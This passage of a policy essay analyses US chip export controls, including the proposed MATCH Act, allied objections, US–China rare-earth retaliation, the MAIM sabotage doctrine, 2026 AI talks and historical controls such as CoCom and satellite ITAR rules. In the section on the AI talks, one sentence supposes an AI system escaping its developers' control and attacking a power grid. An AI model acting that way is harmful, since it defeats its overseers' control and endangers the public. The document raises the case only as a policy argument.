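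The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, so the caps never stopped a shipment. The rule caused resentment and some trouble for planners, but no chip shortage. It also gave friendly governments a reason to doubt that an alliance with the United States guaranteed their supply of chips.

### What the MATCH Act would do

The dispute over equipment returned in April 2026, when senators from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. Washington had usually restricted its own companies first and given allies time to follow. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that Congress now thinks this grace period is over. The bill would work as follows:

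1. The United States asks allied supplier countries to match its restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking machines in China.
2. Within 120 days of the bill becoming law, officials report to Congress on the talks, under an April text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026).
3. If a country has not matched the restrictions within 150 days, the Commerce Department applies them to that country's machines through the foreign direct product rule.
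4. A company that ignores the restrictions could face fines, lose access to American technology or have assets seized.

The deadline is less than half the time the Netherlands took to follow the American controls of October 2022.

The bill's most important new target is immersion DUV lithography. The Netherlands already restricts some of these machines. In April, TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Considers Softening Proposed China Chip Tool Bill* (2026) cited a Reuters report that even a softened version would restrict ASML's immersion systems throughout China. It would also stop foreign companies from supplying the factories of SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC that Washington already bars from receiving American tools.

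Lawmakers have wavered on whether to ban servicing of machines that ASML has already sold to Chinese customers. In late November, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) described such a ban. By December 4, negotiators had settled on requiring American permission instead, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

That concession matters most to people with short timelines. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2030 should care more about servicing than about sales, because a ban on new machines takes about five years to affect AI models. A strict servicing ban could reduce Chinese output much sooner, since lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts.

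### What ASML could lose

The bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That is roughly a year of its sales in China. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, which would be about €9 billion a year at the pace of its record third quarter, when it sold €11.7 billion.

ASML could currently afford to lose its Chinese sales. Its net profit for the quarter was €5 billion, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier. If Chinese sales are as profitable as the rest, losing all of them would cost about €1 billion a quarter and leave ASML with nearly twice its profit of a year before. It might also sell some of the machines to other customers, since AI companies' demand for chips is driving its growth.

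A Dutch member of parliament, Nicole Maes, nevertheless called the bill "disastrous for ASML". Her claim is hard to reconcile with the company's 2026 results, but it would be more plausible after the boom, when ASML might need Chinese customers to keep its factories busy, just as Nvidia might need them to buy its surplus chips. The losses would also spread to ASML's German suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf.

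ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales to China would push Chinese companies to develop their own machines faster. He has an interest in saying so, since ASML would lose those sales. China already tells its chip factories to buy half of their tools at home, so new limits may not speed up Chinese development much. But they would give Chinese toolmakers customers who might otherwise have bought from ASML.

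### Dutch and European objections

The Dutch government's main objection is that each country should set its own export rules. Its foreign ministry said so in November and called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On November 26, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill went "far, far too far" and could end ASML's business in China.

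The Dutch parliament then wrote to the US Congress. According to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026), the letter warned that Washington could undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the restrictions "extremely unwise" while visiting President Emmanuel Macron in Paris.

The European Commission supports the Dutch. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, wants controls between allies to be "agreed, not imposed", according to The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business* (2026). He offered closer coordination with Washington on equal terms. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden sided with the Dutch at a meeting of trade ministers on November 30, according to a Politico report cited in Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control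 bill* (2026).

Šefčovič also defended Europe's existing controls as effective and said there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). This does not address Congress's objection to sales that Dutch rules allow. In April, for example, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, complained that ASML planned to start shipping some DUV machines to China as soon as the autumn, as Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) reports.

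The bill was not yet law in early December. Its supporters want to attach it to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the bill on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval it needed. But Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thinks the bill is too broad and may slip into 2027 while Congress amends it, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

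### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea's costs come mainly from factories that its companies built in China before the controls. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes working memory in Wuxi. In October 2022, the United States exempted these factories from the equipment controls for one year. It made the exemption indefinite in 2023, then announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw the exemption. In December 2025, Reuters reported that the companies had received approval for 2026 only.

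The factories have kept running, so the main harm so far has been uncertainty. But the harm grows with time. A memory factory that cannot install newer machines loses little in a year, but after ten years its products may be obsolete. The companies would then have lost much of the value of their investment, even though no official had ordered the factories to close.

The December 2024 limits on HBM also took Chinese customers away from Samsung and SK Hynix, but memory has been scarce since, so both companies have had other buyers. In the longer run, the limits could help CXMT, which can sell HBM to Huawei without competing against legal Korean imports.

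The MATCH Act could benefit the Korean companies even as it hurts ASML and Tokyo Electron, because the Korean companies' Chinese rivals, CXMT and YMTC, would find it harder to expand without foreign machines. Allies do not all lose from the same control, which makes it harder for them to bargain with Washington as a group.

TSMC lost Huawei, one of its largest customers, in 2020 and has grown rapidly since by selling to others. Cutting China off may make Taiwan itself less safe, because Ben Thompson argues that China has more to lose from attacking Taiwan when it depends on the island's factories. Nobody can measure that effect, but if he is right, Taiwan would suffer first.

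### Data centres in Southeast Asia

Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia have attracted data centres partly because Chinese companies can rent foreign chips there. Malaysia's trade minister said in 2024 that ByteDance planned to invest about $2.1 billion in an AI centre in the country. The November 2026 rule on rented chips threatens that business. It also requires licences to export advanced chips to these countries, even for data centres with no Chinese customers.

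The rule exempts companies with American headquarters, so a Malaysian operator has to wait for a licence that an American competitor nearby does not need. Malaysia had already tried to address American concerns in July 2025, when it began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips, so its government could reasonably question what it gained by cooperating.

The rule dates from November 19, so investment figures do not yet reflect it. Nvidia's reported instruction to stop server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries is the first sign of a cost. A project can probably survive a delay of several months. But investors expect buildings and power connections to earn money for decades, so a long loss of Chinese tenants could make some projects unprofitable.

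### Complaints and actual defections

Allied governments have objected far more often than they have withdrawn cooperation. The Netherlands still withholds EUV machines from China. It joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains, while its ministers were lobbying against the MATCH Act. Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance* reports that Sjoerdsma discussed the dispute with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, the same week.

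Industry figures do not show severe damage either. Japan's equipment association expects its members' sales to rise by 26% in the current fiscal year and 13% in the next, largely because of demand for AI chips and memory. Most of the losses ministers describe are forecasts of what the MATCH Act would do. Governments also have good reason to exaggerate them, because Congress is more likely to soften a bill that seems ruinous.

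Sales figures from a boom understate what allies are giving up, and they leave out the allies' loss of control over their own trade policy, which occurs even if ASML never misses a sale. That loss is hard to value in money, and the Dutch would probably object to it whatever they believed about AI.

### A short sacrifice or a long one

An ally has more reason to give up Chinese sales if it expects the loss to be brief and the result to be decisive. At $9 billion a year, ASML would lose $27 billion in sales over three years and $180 billion over twenty if it found no replacement customers. The Dutch might accept the smaller loss to keep China from dominating the world with AI, but they would have to share the American forecast, and the official case for the controls does not include a date by which AI will be decisive.

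A long period also gives companies time to escape the controls. A European or Japanese toolmaker could try to remove American parts from its machines. This would be very difficult, because a single chip can bring a machine under the foreign direct product rule, and ASML makes light sources in San Diego. Nobody could redesign a lithography machine and its whole supply chain in three years, but companies might make real progress in fifteen if they expected the restrictions to continue.

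Governments can act sooner. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) relays a Reuters report that, if the MATCH Act passes, the Dutch government plans to ask Washington not to enforce it and to consider countermeasures with the EU. A 2023 EU law allows the bloc to retaliate against economic coercion. A government could also defect quietly by granting licences more generously or not adding new machines to its export control list.

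Cooperation can survive long timelines. Governments that expect to need each other for decades can reward reliable partners and punish unreliable ones. If everyone expected the contest to end by 2029, a good reputation afterwards would be worth less. Allies may therefore keep to a long agreement if they helped write it and think the burden is fair.

Defenders of the MATCH Act have a strong reply to complaints about cost, which is that poorly aligned export controls waste every country's sacrifice. If ASML refuses to sell a machine and Nikon supplies a similar one, the Netherlands loses a sale with little effect on China. Delay also has lasting effects, because a machine that ASML ships in 2026 may still be making chips in 2040. The rush of Chinese orders after 2022 shows that delay is a practical problem, and Šefčovič's offer of further talks would not by itself stop the next shipment.

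This is a good argument for matching rules, but a weaker one for imposing them within 150 days. Apart from limits on servicing, the bill would do little to slow Chinese AI before about 2031. Its equipment controls would be most useful if transformative AI is roughly a decade away, which would require allies to enforce them for the whole decade. In that case, a slightly looser agreement that the Dutch and Japanese governments want to keep could hold China back more than a stricter one they keep trying to escape.

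## The record of US–China escalation and the race framing

China has repeatedly retaliated against American chip policy since 2023, a stronger response than the lobbying available to the Netherlands. Treating AI as a decisive race could also raise the risk of war less directly. A government that feared losing might attack its rival's AI projects, and China might become more willing to attack Taiwan once it could no longer buy its best chips there. Neither attack has happened, so both claims rest mostly on argument.

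### Retaliation and the rare-earth truce

China's strongest economic weapon is rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers need for the magnets in cars, drones and missiles. Chinese companies refine about 90% of the world's supply.

| Date | American step | Chinese step soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Tighter chip thresholds | Export licences for graphite, a battery material |
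| December 2024 | Limits on HBM and 140 additions to the Entity List | Ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony |
| April 2025 | Broad new tariffs | Export licences for seven rare earths and their magnets |
| September 2025 | Entity List extended to firms at least half owned by listed ones | Licences for five more rare earths and for some foreign goods containing Chinese ones |
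| June 2026 | More Chinese firms on a Pentagon blacklist | Export ban on ten American firms |
| August 2026 | Several limits on Chinese companies | Export controls on drones, and a security review of imported printers |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips that data centres rent to Chinese companies | Threat of countermeasures |

The order of events does not prove that each American step caused the Chinese step that followed. China's ban of December 2024 came a day after the American rules, so it was almost certainly a response. But the rare-earth restrictions that did the most damage followed President Trump's tariffs of April 2025, not a chip control. Ford closed a Chicago factory for about a week that May because it lacked rare-earth magnets. China had also reportedly cut off rare earths to Japan in 2010, during a dispute over a fishing boat, so it might have restricted them in 2025 even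 without controls on AI chips.

Export controls played a larger part in the next round. In October 2025 China imitated the US foreign direct product rule with rules that would have required foreign companies to get Beijing's permission to export some goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. He and President Xi Jinping then met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30 and agreed to a truce. China suspended its October rules for a year, and the United States suspended its extension of the Entity List.

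Washington had therefore given up an export control, at least temporarily, to get minerals. It had made a similar trade that summer, when it lifted new restrictions on chip design software as China resumed rare-earth shipments. Commerce Secretary Lutnick also linked the return of Nvidia's H20 sales to that bargain. Supporters of the controls should probably worry about this more than about the direct economic damage, because it means Beijing can use minerals to weaken the controls.

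The two governments have mostly avoided large steps since the truce. A June paper from the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, found that both sides had made keeping the truce a priority at their May summit in Beijing. China's retaliation that month was modest. China Money Network's *China Counters US Export Controls on Rare Earth and Defense Firms* (2026) calls it largely symbolic, although two of the ten targets, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are central to American plans to replace Chinese supplies. Analysts in Seth's *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* (2026) warned of more trouble. The truce has not fully restored supplies. In September the White House was still working to return rare-earth shipments to "appropriate levels", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

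BIS issued its rule on rented chips on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also asked for talks. The ministry complained that the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026).

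Xi then welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). China does not appear to have carried out its threat by early December. It has little reason to hurry, since the trade truce runs until January 10 and existing data centres have until February 17 to get licences.

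The record of US–China escalation looks more like controlled bargaining than a spiral towards war. Each side can hurt the other within weeks, which may be why both have kept their steps small. But China's leverage is temporary, because a rare-earth cutoff encourages the United States to build mines and magnet factories, just as chip controls encourage China to build chip factories. The United States is most vulnerable now, before its mines and factories are finished, which is also when people with short timelines most want strict chip controls.

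### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments would sabotage any rival that came close to superintelligence, because the rival's success could leave other countries at its mercy and an accident could harm everyone. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

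A government could escalate in steps:

1. Spy on the project to learn how advanced it is.
2. Damage it secretly, for example by having an insider tamper with a training run.
3. Launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. Bomb the data centres.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of attack alone would stop anyone from trying to dominate the world with AI. They therefore oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which they think would provoke China. They want companies to build data centres far from cities and governments to agree on what each step of escalation would mean, so that an attack would not start a wider war.

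Critics doubt that a government would know when to sabotage a rival's AI project, because satellites can't photograph a better algorithm the way they can a missile silo. METR needed weeks of access to estimate how fast Anthropic was progressing, and a foreign spy would probably learn less. Sabotage may also achieve little, because companies can keep copies of their models and spread their work over many sites. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its secret nuclear weapons programme.

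MAIM also lacks a feature that makes nuclear deterrence fairly stable. A country with secure nuclear weapons can wait until somebody attacks it and then retaliate. Under MAIM, preventive sabotage has to succeed before the rival does, so a nervous government has reason to act early and on poor evidence. And if the United States doubted that China would risk nuclear war by bombing a data centre in Texas, the threat would not deter it.

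Defenders of MAIM can reply that deterrence does not require certainty and that cyberattacks are much cheaper than bombs. But even if the critics are right and the threat deters nobody, governments might still try sabotage. MAIM would then be of little use as a policy, but the sabotage it predicts would still be a worry.

A simple calculation shows when sabotage would look worthwhile to a government:

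p × q × L > C

Here p is the government's estimate of the chance that its rival will gain a decisive advantage, q is the chance that sabotage would prevent this, L is the loss if the rival succeeds, and C is the expected loss from carrying out sabotage, including losses from retaliation. Suppose L is 100 and q is one half. A cyberattack with a C of 10 looks worthwhile once p passes 20%, while a missile strike with a C of 40 looks worthwhile only once p passes 80%.

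The formula does not include how close the rival really is. The government only has to believe that a critical window exists and that its rival is about to use it. Governments have misjudged how close a rival is before. In the late 1950s, many American politicians thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built up its own forces. By September 1961, American intelligence put the Soviet total at only 10 to 25 launchers.

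American controls meant to keep the largest possible lead in AI could affect what Chinese leaders believe, because the controls show how much Washington values that lead. Differences in vocabulary may also cause confusion. The White House said Xi had agreed to use its term for AI, "super intelligence", but Xinhua, China's state news agency, still wrote "artificial intelligence" in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Chinese specialists surely understand the American usage, but in a crisis a boast about dominating "super intelligence" could sound like a reference to the project that MAIM is supposed to deter.

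Expecting AI to arrive late reduces this danger. A government that thinks superintelligence is 15 years away can wait for better information, and China could expect to have many more chips of its own by then.

### Taiwan's chip factories

Ben Thompson worries about Taiwan partly because China might attack it preventively. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, so American AI depends on factories within easy reach of Chinese missiles. Because of the controls, China would lose less than before if a war destroyed those factories. If Chinese leaders also came to think that AI would decide the balance of power, they might see destroying TSMC as a way to stop the United States from winning. Thompson would therefore let Huawei have its chips made at TSMC again.

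One reply is that China still depends on Taiwan for chips. The controls cover only advanced chips, and Chinese customers provided about 11% of TSMC's revenue in 2024. China would also lose far more than chips in a war over Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that such a war would reduce China's output by about 17% in the first year.

Chips may have little influence on the decision in any case. China shelled Taiwanese-controlled islands in 1954 and 1958, decades before TSMC existed. Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026) expected Beijing to press Washington to delay arms sales to Taiwan and change its position on the island's status. A $14 billion arms package was already stuck in a White House review, and Trump had called such sales "a very good negotiating chip".

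Thompson's remedy would also make the American lead harder to preserve. Huawei got a great deal of silicon from TSMC even when it had to break the rules, and it could get much more with legal access. Memory supply would still limit Huawei's production for a time, but China would no longer have to wait for SMIC to improve.

He is probably right about the direction of the effect, but it seems small next to military risk, sanctions and Chinese nationalism. The effect would grow if Beijing became convinced that AI was about to be decisive. On a long timeline, self-sufficiency would reduce China's dependence on TSMC even if the United States lifted the controls tomorrow.

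### Whether China is racing to AGI

Some Chinese companies clearly want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng has described it as DeepSeek's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. The Chinese government has also shown interest. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, called for attention to the development of *tongyong* AI. The word can mean "general" or "general-purpose", so it is unclear whether the Politburo meant AI that matches people at most work.

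The Chinese government's main AI programme, the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, however, concentrates on getting people and companies to use AI and sets no date for AGI. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China's 2017 goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 also covers a broad industry rather than a single breakthrough.

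Spending decisions and purchases are better evidence than stated plans because they involve money. Alibaba planned to invest much less than Microsoft, and Beijing left hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips waiting in Hong Kong. A government in an all-out race to AGI would probably have let them in. Beijing could still have a secret project, or change its mind quickly, since Chinese laboratories are only months behind American ones.

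Chinese commentators do talk about a race. Asia Times (2026) reports that before the September summit, some argued that Washington wanted AI talks because China was gaining the upper hand. They cited China's AI partnerships with 28 countries. The race they describe is for users and influence, which could last for decades and does not require AGI.

The public evidence best supports the view that Chinese companies are pursuing AGI while their government mainly wants self-sufficiency in AI and its widespread use. This weakens the case for an American crash programme, since Sullivan and Feldman saw little need for one if China is not racing. It does much less to weaken the case for controls meant to limit military AI.

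### Whether talk of a race creates one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI as a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing yet. Governments that think they are in a race may take fewer precautions and see less point in cooperating. Each can then cite the others' haste as proof that it was right about the race.

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Critics pointed out that its report gave little evidence of any such programme in China. If Chinese leaders responded by starting one, the commission would appear to have been right.

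Companies also have reasons to talk about a race with China. In a September column, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) observes that Silicon Valley leaders often say China leaves them no choice but to race, even though the fiercest pressure seems to come from one another. The gaps between the companies support this, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are much closer to one another than most Chinese laboratories have been to any of them. If one of the American companies slowed down, it would lose customers to the others before it lost them to DeepSeek.

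The critics have a stronger case about chips than about AGI. American restrictions did push Chinese companies towards Huawei, but there is little sign so far that American rhetoric has pushed Beijing into a crash programme for AGI. Some of the rivalry would exist however American officials described it, because both countries want military AI.

### The AI talks of 2026

The US and Chinese governments resumed official talks on AI safety in 2026 after a gap of about two years, but made little progress at first. They signed nothing on AI in May (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*), and specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the newly announced channels would achieve.

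The September talks produced more. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a channel for each country to tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The American side refused to discuss chip or equipment controls, the issue Beijing most wanted to reopen (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Within a week, Trump and Xi had agreed to set up the channel, start a regular AI dialogue, and speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

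Xi and Trump did not agree on limits. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi as urging safeguards and Trump as resisting them. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In this negotiation, Trump used the race framing to argue against restraint.

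Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. A person who approves a hundred targets a minute could count as taking part. Trump also said that the countries needed some joint guardrails, but Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that he gave no details.

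These agreements could still slightly reduce the danger of preventive action. If an AI system escaped its developers' control and attacked a power grid, a quick message might persuade the other government that nobody had ordered the attack. Bessent also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models. None of this would let China check how close an American laboratory was to superintelligence, which a government considering sabotage would most want to know.

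Export controls did not prevent the talks. China accepted the incident channel even though the controls were not on the agenda, and Xi met Trump three days after the rule on rented chips. By contrast, China suspended nuclear arms talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

The controls may still have made the talks less ambitious. According to Thorbecke's September column, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned beforehand that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. Chinese officials who believe that have reason to reveal little about their models. There is little evidence that the controls helped by giving Washington leverage, because the United States did not offer to loosen them in exchange for anything on safety. Trade, the truce and Trump's relationship with Xi all changed in the same months, so the sequence of events cannot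 show what would have happened without the controls.

### If short timelines are wrong

Retaliation would remain a problem even if American officials pushed back their AGI forecasts. China responds to American restrictions because they hurt its companies, and every additional year of controls gives both governments more occasions to retaliate. China has also learned that restricting rare earth exports can win concessions.

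The danger of sabotage would shrink the most, but only if both governments noticed that the forecasts were wrong. American officials might stop expecting superintelligence in 2029, for example, while Chinese officials suspected a trick. The danger could also return if AI took off quickly in the 2040s. The critical period might then come when China had far more computing power, and with the two rivals well matched, each might believe it could win.

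Taiwan would become somewhat safer from an attack meant to stop American AI, though the older reasons for a war would remain. The incident channel would be worth keeping in any case, because AI systems can already carry out cyberattacks that one government might blame on the other.

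## Earlier export controls that lasted for decades

If AI takes much longer than American officials expect, the chip controls could stay in force for ten or twenty years. The United States has kept technology controls for that long before. It joined its allies in restricting sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994, and it limited exports of fast computers throughout the 1990s. From 1999 to 2014, it licensed commercial satellite exports under the rules for weapons. Some of these controls became outdated faster than others, depending on how fast the product improved, whether buyers could find a substitute, and who had the power to change the rule.

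### CoCom and Soviet computers

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in January 1950. It had no treaty and could not punish a member, as the Office of Technology Assessment explained in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979). Members decided unanimously which goods to withhold from Communist countries, and each government enforced the decisions under its own laws.

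The Soviet Union was far behind the United States in computing. It made about 800 computers in 1970, while the United States made about 16,000, according to the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971). That is 5% of American output, and Huawei's computing power this year is a similar share of Nvidia's. CIA analysts estimated in *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) that the lag was three years or more for computer memory and over ten for the best magnetic storage, and they expected it to grow. Espionage and smuggling did not close the gap. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) reports that the United States led in 15 of 20 military technologies in 1990, up from 13 in 1986.

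CoCom's part in this is much less clear. The CIA's main list of causes in 1985 included rigid planning, secrecy, production quotas and poor customer support, but not export controls. According to Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, the agency estimated the semiconductor gap at eight to nine years a year later and thought controls were only "possibly" a factor.

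Soviet industry often made poor use of the technology it did get. A Japanese company sold it a complete factory that could make 120 million bits of one kind of computer memory a year. In its first 18 months, the factory made fewer than eight million bits because the quality of Soviet metals was too low. In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, the state tourism operator and even the Soviet Olympic Committee trying to get the same IBM computer.

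Others give the embargo more credit. Leese (2023) treats it as part of a wider campaign that put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage, and Cappiello argues in *Minding the Gap* that policies on both sides widened the gap far more than expected. The CIA thought that acquiring a complete foreign factory or detailed production know-how could temporarily narrow a particular gap, which suggests that withholding them had some effect. The embargo probably worsened a problem that Soviet planning had created, but nobody has measured by how much.

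The shortage also had little effect on the Soviet armed forces. The CIA believed that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military projects and that other users went short. Chip controls on China have a similar weakness, because a weapons laboratory needs far fewer chips than a national economy does.

### How allied consent wore away

The United States had great leverage over its allies at first. In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of the region's trade with Eastern Europe. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. CoCom's list of embargoed goods reached 285 items in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958. It stood at about 150 in the 1970s.

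Members also granted more exceptions, whose value rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. Computers were among the goods most often exempted. In 1977 CoCom rejected only 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. Yet American exporters filed about half of all requests, because they often had the best computers to sell.

That combination annoyed the allies. West German officials complained that American decisions were slow and unpredictable, and French officials suspected Washington of delaying French sales to help American firms. But strict controls could also hurt American companies. In 1978 President Carter refused to let Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS, and the contract eventually went to a French company.

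Even so, the Office of Technology Assessment found that officials in all three allied countries it studied still saw some use in CoCom in 1979, long after American aid had stopped holding it together. Japan, for example, could point to CoCom's list when it did not want to sell something sensitive to China. The United States also made concessions when it had to. According to Cain's *Computers and the Cold War*, Washington kept Britain engaged by letting it sell its slower computers to the East.

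CoCom's members stayed in for decades partly because they could loosen its controls. A stricter agreement might have hurt Soviet industry more, but American officials in 1979 feared that pressing for major changes would break up the organisation.

### Fast computers in the 1990s

The United States also limited exports of fast computers to countries such as China and Russia. Exporters needed a licence for any computer above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). This rating of raw speed does not show how well a computer performs a particular task.

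| Date | Limit for China and Russia (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, and 6,500 for military ones from January 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for both |
| By January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The figure for January 2001 comes from The Register (2001) and the others from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress. Presidents changed the limits seven times between 1993 and January 2002, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), and raised them nearly a thousandfold, or the equivalent of doubling them about every ten months.

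Ordinary computers overtook the limits in three ways. Single processors became faster. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) shows that a Motorola chip on sale in October 1999 was rated at 2,469 MTOPS, above the limit for military buyers. Manufacturers also put more processors in one machine, and eight Intel processors together reached 8,983 MTOPS. Finally, users could link many cheap computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the control system "ineffective" because clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit was 28,000.

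The rules made this easier because they mainly restricted complete computers. In 1999 American companies could sell processors of up to 1,900 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China and Russia without a licence, and the buyers could assemble the computers themselves.

But the government may have given up some limits too early. A Stanford University team told it in 1995 that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be impossible to control by 1997. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence for that prediction, and concluded that China and Russia could not readily buy computers above even 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. After the 1996 change, the number of licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

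The same thing happened in 2002. The government justified the limit of 190,000 by predicting that ten companies would sell computers of about that speed early in the year. When GAO asked the companies that May, only one was making such a computer. Officials had relied on what the industry told them instead of studying foreign supply themselves.

The State Department replied that clusters had made the limit pointless anyway. But an October 2001 Defense Department analysis had concluded that a cluster was less capable than a single fast computer, and scientists at Los Alamos told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. The controls could still have inconvenienced China somewhat, even though they could not keep it from reaching a given speed.

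The president could change the limits himself, although from late 1997 he had to justify each change to Congress. This flexibility kept the government from requiring licences for millions of desktop computers. It also let companies that wanted to sell more computers supply the forecasts used to set the limits.

### Satellites after 1999

American satellite makers used to launch some of their satellites on Chinese rockets. After two launches failed in the mid-1990s, two of these companies, Hughes and Loral, allegedly helped China find out why, and officials worried that this had helped China's missile programme. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons exports.

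According to the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, a single American part brought a foreign satellite under these rules. Foreign manufacturers therefore had a reason to avoid American parts altogether. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began marketing satellites as "ITAR-free".

The American share of the market fell sharply. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) cites a government study that put it at 63% in 1996–98 and 41% in 2002–05. Merton gives a steeper fall, from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. In Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, said the share was "permanently lost". But Hoffner's figures show that the American share had risen to 69% in 2013, while the strict rules were still in force. Merton puts the later recovery at only about 50%.

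Hoffner thinks the rules caused much less of the fall than people assume:

- **Timing:** The industry counts revenue when a satellite is launched, usually at least three years after the order. The high share of 1996–98 therefore came largely from satellites ordered in the early 1990s, when weapons rules also applied. The first ITAR-free satellite did not count until its launch in April 2005.
- **Recession:** The dot-com crash bankrupted several American space companies in the same years.
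- **The product itself:** Investigators found that the best-selling ITAR-free satellite contained American parts, because some suppliers had not obtained licences. By 2013 its maker had given up on the idea.

These are good reasons to doubt that ITAR caused most of the decline, but the recovery does not show that the rules were harmless. American companies told the government that licensing problems had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, about 1% of American space revenue. Breaking Defense cites an industry association's estimate of $21 billion in lost satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009, more than three times as much per year. Both figures come from companies that wanted looser rules.

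Congress had written the satellite controls into law, so only Congress could undo them. In April 2012 the State and Defense Departments asked it to let the executive branch decide which rules applied to satellites, according to the Satellite Industry Association. Congress agreed in the defence act for fiscal 2013, and most commercial satellites left the weapons list in November 2014, 16 years after the original law.

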